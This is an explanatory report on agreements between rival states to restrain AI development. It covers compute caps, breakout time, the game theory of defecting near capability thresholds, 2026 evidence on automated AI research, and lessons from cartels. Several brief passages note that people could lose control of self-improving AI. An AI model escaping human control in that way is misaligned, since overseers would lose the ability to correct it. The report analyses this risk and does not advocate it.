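# Capability thresholds and the temptation to break agreements on AI restraint

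## What a restraint agreement is, and what it means to defect from one

A restraint agreement is an arrangement between rival states or companies to limit how far or how fast they develop artificial intelligence (AI). It may be a signed treaty or a tacit arrangement in which each side holds back only because it sees the other do so. Interest in such agreements comes mostly from fears that people could lose control of very advanced AI, or that one state could use it to overpower the rest.

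A single country could also slow down alone, but this would probably achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

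One difficulty with binding rivals to an agreement is that the gain from breaking it can change while it is in force. The gain may stay small for years and then rise steeply as some capability comes within reach, such as AI that can do AI research by itself. A *threshold* is a level of capability at which the consequences of a small further advance change sharply. To *defect* is to break a restraint agreement, either secretly or by openly leaving it and racing ahead.

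### Forms of restraint

The most concrete form of restraint agreement is a cap on training compute. Developers train an AI model by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips, and they measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The cap is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

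The MIRI team chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, a problem called *threshold uncertainty*. A cap limits computation as a proxy for capability. Because algorithms and data improve, a model trained at the cap in a few years will be more capable than one trained at the cap today, perhaps much more, so a party can obey the cap and still approach the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

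For that reason the same draft adds a second form of restraint, a ban on named activities. For example, a ban on fully automated AI research would let companies use AI to write code, but not let AI systems choose the experiments, run them and train their own successors without people directing the work. The MIRI draft goes further and would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task). Interviews and whistleblowers would help to check compliance. The draft aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, which the forecasters it cites gave median dates for between 2028 and 2033. Such a ban is hard to define. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty of this kind, concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Definition is also difficult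 because a laboratory can hand over its research to machines one task at a time.

Rivals can also agree on *pacing*, which means developing AI no faster than safety work or institutions can keep up, instead of stopping. Two governments might agree, for instance, that neither will train a model with more than three times the compute of its last one until that last model has passed outside testing. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of early proposals, describes a related idea called differential intellectual progress, under which funders and review boards arrange for safety research to advance faster than capabilities research. It also gives the standard objection that nobody knows with confidence which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down. Under a pacing agreement, both sides approach the threshold by design, so the agreement postpones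 the question of what they will do when they reach it.

### Ways of defecting

In a secret breach, a party stays in the agreement but hides the forbidden work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that the difficulty of verifying compliance might make AI agreements infeasible even where states can agree on the rules. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an abstract on AI arms races, gave an early reason, which was that a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large, identifiable equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. That contrast has since weakened because frontier training now takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, and Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on this. The contrast could strengthen again if better algorithms let a small cluster do the work of a large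 one.

A party that withdraws openly announces that it is leaving the agreement, perhaps under a clause that allows it to. Its rivals learn of the decision at once, but the party can then put all its chips and staff to work and move faster than it could in secret.

Defection is hardest to police when a party prepares for it legally. The party can buy chips, recruit staff and improve its methods while staying below the cap, then break the rules quickly at the end. Only the final step is defection, so the rival has no breach to object to until very late. To make this harder, the MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

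### Distance, response time and breakout time

Whether any of these routes succeeds depends on timing. Suppose states A and B have agreed on a cap. A's *distance to the threshold* is how many months of unrestrained work it would need to cross the threshold. B's *response time* is the time from the start of a breach until B has detected it and acted effectively against it. Suppose A's distance is twelve months and B's response time is six, with four months to detect the breach and two to act.

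If A begins a secret breach on 1 January, B's response takes effect at the end of June. By then A has wrecked the agreement and alerted B, but is still six months short of the capability threshold.

Suppose instead that A waits until permitted progress has brought it within four months of the threshold. If A then starts a breach on 1 January, it crosses the threshold at the end of April, just as B notices that something is wrong and two months before B's response arrives. A can cross before B responds once its distance from the threshold falls below B's response time, which is six months in this example, and it can get that close without breaking any rule.

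Because the definition includes the word "effectively", a diplomatic protest does not end the response time, and sanctions end it only if they stop or badly slow the work. Proposals for enforcement therefore range from sanctions and visa bans to the destruction of data centres. Destroying data centres is a form of *preventive action*, meaning sabotage, attack or coercion intended to stop a rival before it becomes stronger. Shulman and Armstrong explained why a late response might achieve nothing. Other states can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a state that had secretly carried out an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors, might be strong enough to withstand the sanctions.

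*Breakout time is* the time a party would need to reach the forbidden capability once it decides to defect. The term is familiar from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 deal with Iran made it a policy measure. It can be shorter than the distance to the threshold, because an agreement may forbid something well short of the threshold to leave a margin. It can also be longer. If A's chips all sit in facilities that B's inspectors watch, A may need three months to assemble a hidden cluster before its four months of work can start. Its breakout time is then seven months, and B, which needs six, responds in time.

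If A withdraws openly, it can use its known chips immediately and cross the threshold in four months. But B doesn't have to discover a violation first, so it can act in two. With these timings, A gains by withdrawing openly only once it is less than two months from the threshold.

### Advantage thresholds and danger thresholds

So far the threshold has been something a party wants to cross, which is true of some thresholds. The first party to cross an *advantage threshold* gains a large and lasting lead over its rivals. At the extreme, this lead is a *decisive strategic advantage*, large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. An AI system that could reliably locate every enemy missile submarine might give its owner such an advantage, and it would pose little danger to its owner.

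A *danger threshold* is a capability level beyond which everyone faces a risk of disaster, including whoever crosses it. If a freely available model could guide an amateur through making a new pathogen, the country that released it would be as exposed as any other and would have gained no lead.

The same capability may offer a decisive advantage and also risk catastrophe, as Shulman and Armstrong argued of an intelligence explosion. A state that started one a few months before its rivals could be many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. The same event could go wrong and kill everyone. They stressed that an accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. A state that considers only the risk to itself therefore accepts more risk than humanity as a whole would want.

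### The commitment problem and two payoff patterns

In a *commitment problem*, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Suppose A is twelve months from a capability threshold and sincerely intends to keep the cap. B can see that A will face a different choice at four months, whatever A intends now. B may therefore refuse the deal, even though both would prefer it to a race.

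Two simple models from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game called the stag hunt, describe the incentives involved. The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave and catch a hare alone. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes for A, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| Outcome | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in the stag hunt |
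|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, but they call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. An agreement therefore has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing a breach. In the stag hunt, A wants to hold back so long as B does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it holds back when *p* is above one half. An agreement can therefore work by reassuring each side that the other will hold back.

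An advantage threshold raises the payoff from racing alone, which pushes the rivals towards the prisoner's dilemma. A danger threshold lowers that payoff, because the lone racer also bears the risk of disaster, and pushes them towards the stag hunt. When one capability is both kinds of threshold, which game the rivals face depends on how likely each side thinks disaster is, and the two sides may disagree. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic or most careless view of the risk to take the lead.

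Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, notes that scholars have sometimes modelled arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas with imperfect information. In a repeated game, the prospect of losing future cooperation can deter a party from cheating. But it is a weak deterrent if cheating once, at the right moment, would give that party a lead its rivals could not close.

### Where the question came from

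Around 2010, a small literature developed on whether states could agree to restrain AI. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and leave more time to make it safe. Others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, as they thought it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman took up this dispute and examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that AI's unprecedented power to destabilise could lead heads of government to cooperate more than usual, and that early AI systems could help by sifting surveillance data for signs of forbidden projects.

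The same survey sets out the replies. Mark Gubrud argued that automation could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. The economist James Miller thought that most nations could end up violating a treaty that all of them had an interest in keeping, because a secret programme would be easy to run. He added that a state losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike.

By 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had sharpened the comparison, arguing that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. They reasoned that deterrence keeps the threat from one more nuclear power tolerable, while the mere development of an AI capable of an intelligence explosion exposes every state to an accident or to domination. To show that a lead of months or years was plausible, they pointed to the first five nuclear powers, which tested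 their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, the Soviet Union with much help from espionage. They cautioned that the Manhattan Project offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe, because its scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere but judged it extremely improbable. Their argument for a winner-take-all race also depends on the intelligence explosion speeding up progress a great deal, which remains in dispute.

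*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. The 2016 journal version reports a surprising result, that the risk can also grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought these ideas to a wide readership in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, the chapter argues that a large prize for finishing first can create a "race dynamic" in which every project sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict and a fairer division of the benefits. Bostrom thought the division might be easier to agree on than people expect, because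 extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued in the same guide that the model is probably too simple. He said that safety and capability do not always trade off, since customers may reward careful firms and many researchers may care about safety for its own sake. He also said that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve once it reaches a certain point. If progress is long and incremental, a highly secretive international project makes less sense.

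Bostrom's advice applies most directly to agreements made far from a threshold. He recommended starting early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from collaboration and so nobody has a lead to protect. He acknowledged that few people take the matter seriously at that stage. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suspected governments would act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that made human-level AI look real to the public. Goertzel and Pitt warned that human-level AI might then arrive before an arms control treaty could be negotiated.

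## Whether the rewards of advanced AI jump at a threshold

A party has a special reason to defect near a threshold only if crossing it brings far more benefit than earlier advances did. If each month of progress were about as valuable as the last, the temptation to defect would stay roughly level. The two usual candidates for a jump in benefit are AI that automates AI research and AI that makes one state militarily unbeatable. Nobody has been able to rule out a jump from automating AI research. The argument for a jump from military AI is weak if the rival has nuclear weapons.

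### How AI research could feed on itself

AI companies improve their models partly by using more chips and partly by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. AI can do some of the research needed to find those algorithms. A better model writes code and runs experiments faster, and those experiments lead to better algorithms, which produce a still better model that speeds up the next round of research.

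This loop does not guarantee a jump, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, progress explodes only if self-improvement speeds up research more than diminishing returns slow it down. Suppose a company takes twelve months to double its AI's research ability, and each doubling of ability doubles the speed of its research. Later doublings will then come faster only if each needs less than twice as much work as the one before. If each needs one and a half times as much, the next takes nine months and the one after takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the next takes eighteen months and the one after takes twenty-seven.

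Below that line, a small lead grows. A rival that starts six months late is half a doubling behind when the leader completes its first doubling. By the time the leader completes its sixth, a little over three years after starting, the rival is nearly two doublings behind.

A second reason to expect a threshold is that the human share of the work may limit the speed of research until AI can do nearly all of it. Suppose AI does its share almost instantly. When it does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% research goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of its own use of AI, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power also limits progress. If a fifth of all research time is spent waiting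 for experiments to run on scarce chips, research can never go more than five times as fast, however much of the rest AI takes over.

Two researchers weigh these limits in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They say an acceleration might stall for lack of data, chips or experiments, or because AI became good at research without improving at much else. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They are least certain about how much a more capable model raises the rate at which researchers find better algorithms. They also note that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth keep accelerating,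 or research that runs without people. Only the last two would be thresholds of the kind that matters for a restraint agreement.

### How much research AI was doing in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

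Anthropic said the same month that its Claude AI "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, with people supervising. Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

These numbers are weak evidence about the pace of discovery. An agent that spends a day on a useless idea adds as much to OpenAI's count of workdays as one that finds a better algorithm. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. Its researchers are running more experiments, but they have many more chips to run them on. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

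METR ran its own test outside the companies, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then set six AI models to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the models started from a program that people had already optimised heavily.

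Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. They start from the common observation that agents work by themselves but take only the low-hanging fruit. If each new model can reach a little higher, AI's contribution rises gradually. A jump would require a model that can suddenly reach most of the tree, or one that improves its successor so much that the top soon comes within reach.

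None of the 2026 measures settles which of these is happening. To find out, an outsider would need to know how much each gain in capability speeds up the search for the next one. The METR note says AI companies could release much more of the relevant data. A rival government trying to judge how close a company is to a threshold has the same problem, probably with less data.

### Whether a lead grows or fades

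Faster research creates an advantage threshold only if the leader can keep what it gains. If rivals copy each discovery within weeks, everyone speeds up together. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, explores this for RAND, an American research organisation, with a model of two competing economies, a leader and a follower. Both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any job a human can. The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. The equation for quality is:

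growth of the quality gap = φ + λ × (quality gap) + β × (gap in use)

Here φ is a temporary head start and β is how much an economy's AI improves through use. The important term is λ, which is negative when copying and obsolescence reduce the lead, and positive when being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma lets λ range from −0.30 to 0.50. If λ is 0.50 and nothing else affects the gap, a leader whose AI is twice as good as its rival's would have AI four times as good after about 17 months, and sixteen times as good after another 17.

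The upper limit comes from a chain of rough assumptions. About every six months, better software doubles what a given amount of computing can achieve, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this four times as fast, which would add 3 × 1.4 to the rate. Sytsma then assumes that half of the software progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives roughly 0.5. Nobody has measured the share that stays with the leader, and if it were a twentieth instead of a quarter, the limit would be about 0.1.

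The report describes 4,000 runs of the model, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and the other parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In a little over 20% of runs, the forces that close the gap were stronger. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, and λ was positive in 96% of those runs. In the rest, the lead also reinforced itself, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

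These shares can't be read as probabilities, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from its range, which made it positive in five runs out of eight from the start. The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances against the leader. But some of its patterns don't depend on how often each case came up. The length of the head start made little difference to whether the economies diverged, though it affected how far. A party considering defection might therefore gain a lasting advantage from a three-month lead if λ is positive, but see a two-year lead fade if λ is negative.

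The follower's chances of recovering also depend on λ. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then restricts the leader's access to chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where λ was negative, but in only 12% of those where it was positive.

Even with a positive λ, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average. The model therefore has a sharp threshold between two kinds of future, and the long-run value of being ahead jumps there, but crossing it brings no sudden reward. The long-run gain could still tempt a government that plans a decade ahead, but the other side would have longer to respond than if victory came overnight.

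The first party to build AI that improves itself could also lose its lead to that AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* repeats the older warning that people might lose control of such systems.

### Whether AI could bring decisive military power

A decisive strategic advantage would have to come from more than wealth. The most common proposal is that AI could disable a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI might find every submarine and mobile launcher so that the attacker could destroy them all at once, or run a missile defence good enough to stop any surviving missiles. Another proposal is an overwhelming cyber attack on the rival's command systems. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND suggest that AI-driven research might suddenly produce "wonder weapons". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add expertly designed influence operations,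 though they stress that all of these capabilities are speculative.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that none of this is likely to defeat a well-prepared nuclear power. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time, and the attacker can never rehearse it under real conditions. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets would destroy them all only 37% of the time, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds reliably, since thousands of untested steps would have to go right.

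The defender can also adapt without advanced AI. It can multiply decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and give its forces random codes on paper. If AI made the oceans transparent, Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance. A cyber attack on command systems would probably wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or an invasion. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He grants that an AI that could control people's minds would overturn this argument, but he considers such an AI fanciful.

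The argument is strongest for threats to a nuclear state's survival. Fearon accepts that better targeting and cyber attacks could help whichever state exploits them first to seize or hold less vital territory, and he gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where they might matter. States without nuclear weapons would be even more exposed. A government might want such a lead badly enough to break an agreement, even if the lead could never let it dominate the world.

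The time needed to adopt new technology also makes a sudden military jump less likely. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories have built the drones and soldiers have learned to fight with them, which takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. He adds that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies develop the technology first and then putting it to better use.

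*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether reaching a particular level of AI brings victory. Advocates of racing tend to imagine a level that beats any rival one step behind. But if AI improves in small steps, a decisive advantage may require a large lead, such as being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15. A party that cheats on an agreement needs only a short head start at the right moment if a one-level lead is enough, but has to hide the breach for much longer if it needs a lead of fifteen levels. In the second case, rivals who advance together can also pass level 30 without either gaining an advantage.

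Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could build such a large lead. A well-resourced state can probably steal a finished model, since in 2025 AI companies were thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, and stopping such a state would take the fifth. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or sabotage the leader when it gets too far ahead. An intelligence explosion might happen too fast for these countermeasures, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control of the AI, in which case no state gets the advantage. They admit that none of this is conclusive, partly because AI may come to help prevent theft more than it helps thieves.

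They model the argument by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about a decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is a smaller change than it sounds. If the other side holds back, a party now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the other side races, the party gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so restraint still depends on each side being confident that the other will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise this, and the rest of their case is that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. The game would become a stag hunt only if racing alone gave a party less than 3.

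### What leaders believe about the threshold

Mueller argues that the rate of progress towards AGI and its real effects matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a government that thinks its rival will soon be able to launch one has a reason to attack first. It has the same reason to break an agreement and try to gain that ability itself.

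Patell and Guest similarly say it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they think foreign governments could fear an American one enough to take preventive action. To show how such fears form, they cite Chinese military researchers, who repeatedly linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power after its AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. A government that reads company news this way may see a military threshold approaching when a laboratory announces progress in automated research.

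Beliefs can also change faster than the technology. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the same collection, expects the greatest danger in the period before AGI arrives, when states know little about their rivals' capabilities and intentions. The companies' own statements can add to the alarm. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its figures on research automation in September 2026, while its chief scientist warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown. A foreign government could take that as evidence of caution or as evidence that the threshold was close.

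The two sides of an agreement may disagree about whether the rewards jump at a threshold. Suppose A thinks that nothing special happens when AI takes over the last few research tasks, and keeps automating them as the agreement allows. If B thinks the first to finish will dominate the other, it may mistake A's ordinary progress for the start of a breakout and begin a secret programme.

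## How the gain from cheating changes with distance from the threshold

A party that breaks an agreement far from a threshold has to keep the breach going for a long time before it gains much, and every month gives its rival another chance to stop it. Close to the threshold, it needs to avoid detection for only a few weeks. The temptation to cheat therefore grows as the threshold gets nearer, and grows fastest just before the threshold is reached.

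### A small model of a breach

The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. State A has an agreement with state B and is *d* months of unrestrained work away from an advantage threshold. Staying in the agreement is worth 0 to A, and crossing the threshold first is worth 100. If B stops A before A crosses, A gets −10 because it loses the agreement and faces sanctions.

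Once A starts a secret breach, B stops it at a constant rate of *q* = 0.2 a month. This gives B about an 18% chance of stopping the breach in any one month, and a breach that went on until B stopped it would last five months on average. A succeeds only if it gets through all *d* months, which has a probability of e^(−*qd*), where e is about 2.718. A's expected gain from cheating is therefore:

100 × e^(−*qd*) − 10 × (1 − e^(−*qd*)) = 110e^(−*qd*) − 10

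| Distance to the threshold | Chance that A crosses | A's expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1% | −9 |
| 12 months | 9% | 0 |
| 6 months | 30% | 23 |
| 3 months | 55% | 50 |
| 1 month | 82% | 80 |

A breaks even on cheating when it is twelve months from the threshold. Getting one month closer adds about 0.2 to its expected gain from cheating when it is two years away, and about 16 when it is two months away.

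The gain from cheating rises as A nears the threshold because A receives the whole prize only on reaching it. Suppose instead that there is no threshold and A gains 2 for each month it works beyond the cap. A breach lasts five months on average, so A expects to gain 10 and then lose 10 when B stops it. The expected gain is 0 whether A starts today or in three years. If each month were worth 3, A would expect to gain 5 whenever it started, so it would have reason to break the agreement from its first day.

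Years of compliance are good evidence that an agreement will last when payoffs are smooth, but much weaker evidence when there is a threshold ahead. A complied 24 months before the threshold because it would not have gained from cheating, and B cannot infer from this how A will behave six months before it.

### Detection, punishment and the size of the prize

In the basic model, cheating brings a net gain during the last twelve months before the threshold. The next table shows how this period changes when one or two of the model's numbers change.

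| Change to the model | Cheating pays within |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| B stops breaches twice as fast (*q* = 0.4) | 6 months |
| Penalty of 100 instead of 10 | 3.5 months |
| Both of these | 1.7 months |
| Staying in the agreement is worth 20 | 6.5 months |
| Crossing first is worth 1,000 | 23 months |
| B cannot stop a breach in its first two months | 14 months |

Heavier penalties shorten the period before the threshold when cheating pays, but they cannot eliminate it, because a party that crosses successfully escapes punishment. Even a penalty of 1,000 would leave about two weeks in which cheating pays. A day before the threshold, A is almost certain to get its 100, so the penalty for failing barely affects its decision. Faster detection also cannot eliminate this period unless B can stop a breach instantly.

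The zone where a party gains from cheating disappears only if staying in the agreement is worth at least as much as crossing the threshold first. An agreement might achieve this by sharing the benefits of AI generously. A shared risk of disaster could have the same effect by making crossing less attractive.

If crossing the threshold first is worth ten times as much, the zone where a government gains from cheating only about doubles in length. Two governments could therefore disagree widely about the value of a decisive lead and still roughly agree about when cheating becomes worthwhile.

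A delay before B can act at all is more harmful, because each month of delay lengthens the zone by a month. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect in a model of two AI companies that can race or hold back. In one version, each company's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time, until the company deploys them. A longer lag lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it harder to keep both companies holding back.

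The constant rate *q* is a simplification. A breach may become easier to notice as it grows, since more people know about it and the hidden chips use more power. B's chance of stopping A would then start low and rise, which would make the edge of the tempting zone sharper. In the extreme case, B always stops a breach after exactly five months, so A gets −10 if it starts more than five months from the threshold and 100 if it starts closer. The opening example also uses a fixed response time.

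### How the distance shrinks while everyone complies

Better algorithms can move a party into the zone where cheating is tempting, even if it obeys a compute cap. *Effective compute* is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that finds a way to train the same model with half the operations has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

Suppose the threshold requires 100 times the effective compute that the cap allows today. How long software improvements alone would take to close this gap depends on how fast efficiency improves. The table also shows how long they would take if the gap turns out to be ten times larger.

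| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a gap of 100 times | Time to close a gap of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4 times | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

The fourfold rate comes from Sytsma's RAND model, which roughly assumes that efficiency doubles every six months. The rates of 3 and 6 allow for some error on either side. The rate of 16 applies if AI makes the research twice as fast, since two years of progress would fit into one. Sytsma supposed that fully automated research would go four times as fast. Efficiency would then improve 256-fold in a year, and the hundredfold gap would close in about ten months with the cap still in force.

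All of these rates are uncertain. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made the training of a small model 33 times faster, which is three quarters of the way to 100 times faster on a logarithmic scale. But a method that helps a small model may do less for a very large one, or more. The contest also measures time, so some of the gain may come from keeping the chips busier, which wouldn't help under a cap on operations.

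An agreement could slow these gains, because researchers test new algorithms by training models and a cap limits the size of their tests. Efficiency might improve slowly if states also obeyed a research ban like the one in the MIRI draft, but inspectors who only count chips would not notice violations of the ban.

Converting a gap in effective compute into months also requires knowing how fast a party could move once it dropped the cap. Suppose A could then use all its chips and multiply its effective compute by ten every six months. With a 100-fold gap, A is twelve months from the threshold and has nothing to gain by cheating.

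If efficiency improves sixfold a year while everybody obeys the cap, the remaining gap falls to 10 after about 15 months. A is then six months from the threshold, and its expected gain from cheating is 23. Less than eight months later, A is three months away and the gain is 50, although A has done nothing B could object to. If researchers publish their methods, B gets closer at the same speed.

### Lessons from cartels and trade agreements

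Economists have studied when agreements that no court can enforce are most likely to fail. Their standard example is a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. Cartels are usually illegal, so the members cannot sue a firm that undercuts them and can only threaten it with a price war.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, showed that the temptation to cheat on a cartel is often greatest when demand is high. Their working paper of two years earlier, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, sets out the argument for *N* firms that share a market equally. A firm that shades its price slightly takes all the customers for one period and earns about *N* times its usual profit. The other firms then cut their prices to cost for good. If Π is a firm's usual profit in the current period and *K*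 is the present value of the future profits it would lose, cheating pays when:

(*N* − 1) × Π > *K*

Demand in this model varies randomly and independently from one period to the next, so a boom raises Π but leaves *K* unchanged.

Suppose five firms each earn 10 in a normal period, and a price war would cost each of them 60. Cheating would gain a firm only 40, so nobody cheats. In a boom, each firm could earn 20, and cheating would gain it 80. The cartel can still survive if it lowers its price until each firm earns only 15, because cheating would then gain a firm 60, no more than the price war would cost it. A well-run cartel therefore requires less restraint from its members when they could gain more by cheating.

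Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their model in price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, and in cement prices, which tended to fall when demand rose. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, only partly supports their model. Prices in industries with high profit margins moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the model predicts, but the study found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions.

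Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991), replaced the assumption that today's demand has no bearing on tomorrow's with a demand cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, when a price war would cost them little. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains this by comparing two moments with equal demand. A firm that cheats gives up much more future profit if demand is rising than if it is falling.

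How long a boom is likely to last also matters. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) models demand as switching at random between fast and slow growth. The cartel's best price in booms may rise if fast growth tends to continue and fall if it tends to reverse.

As an AI capability threshold approaches, the immediate gain from cheating rises, and the parties have less future cooperation to lose. A boom can also tempt cartel members to cheat, but a cartel that survives it goes back to normal business. Once one party crosses an AI threshold that gives it an advantage, there may be no cooperation to return to.

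Suppose either side could gain 50 at once by cheating, which would end an agreement worth 2 a month to each. If both sides expect the agreement to last indefinitely and value each month 2% less than the one before, a cheater would lose 98 in future benefits, so neither cheats. If they expect somebody to cross the threshold in six months, the rest of the agreement is worth only about 11, and the threat of ending it is no longer enough to deter cheating.

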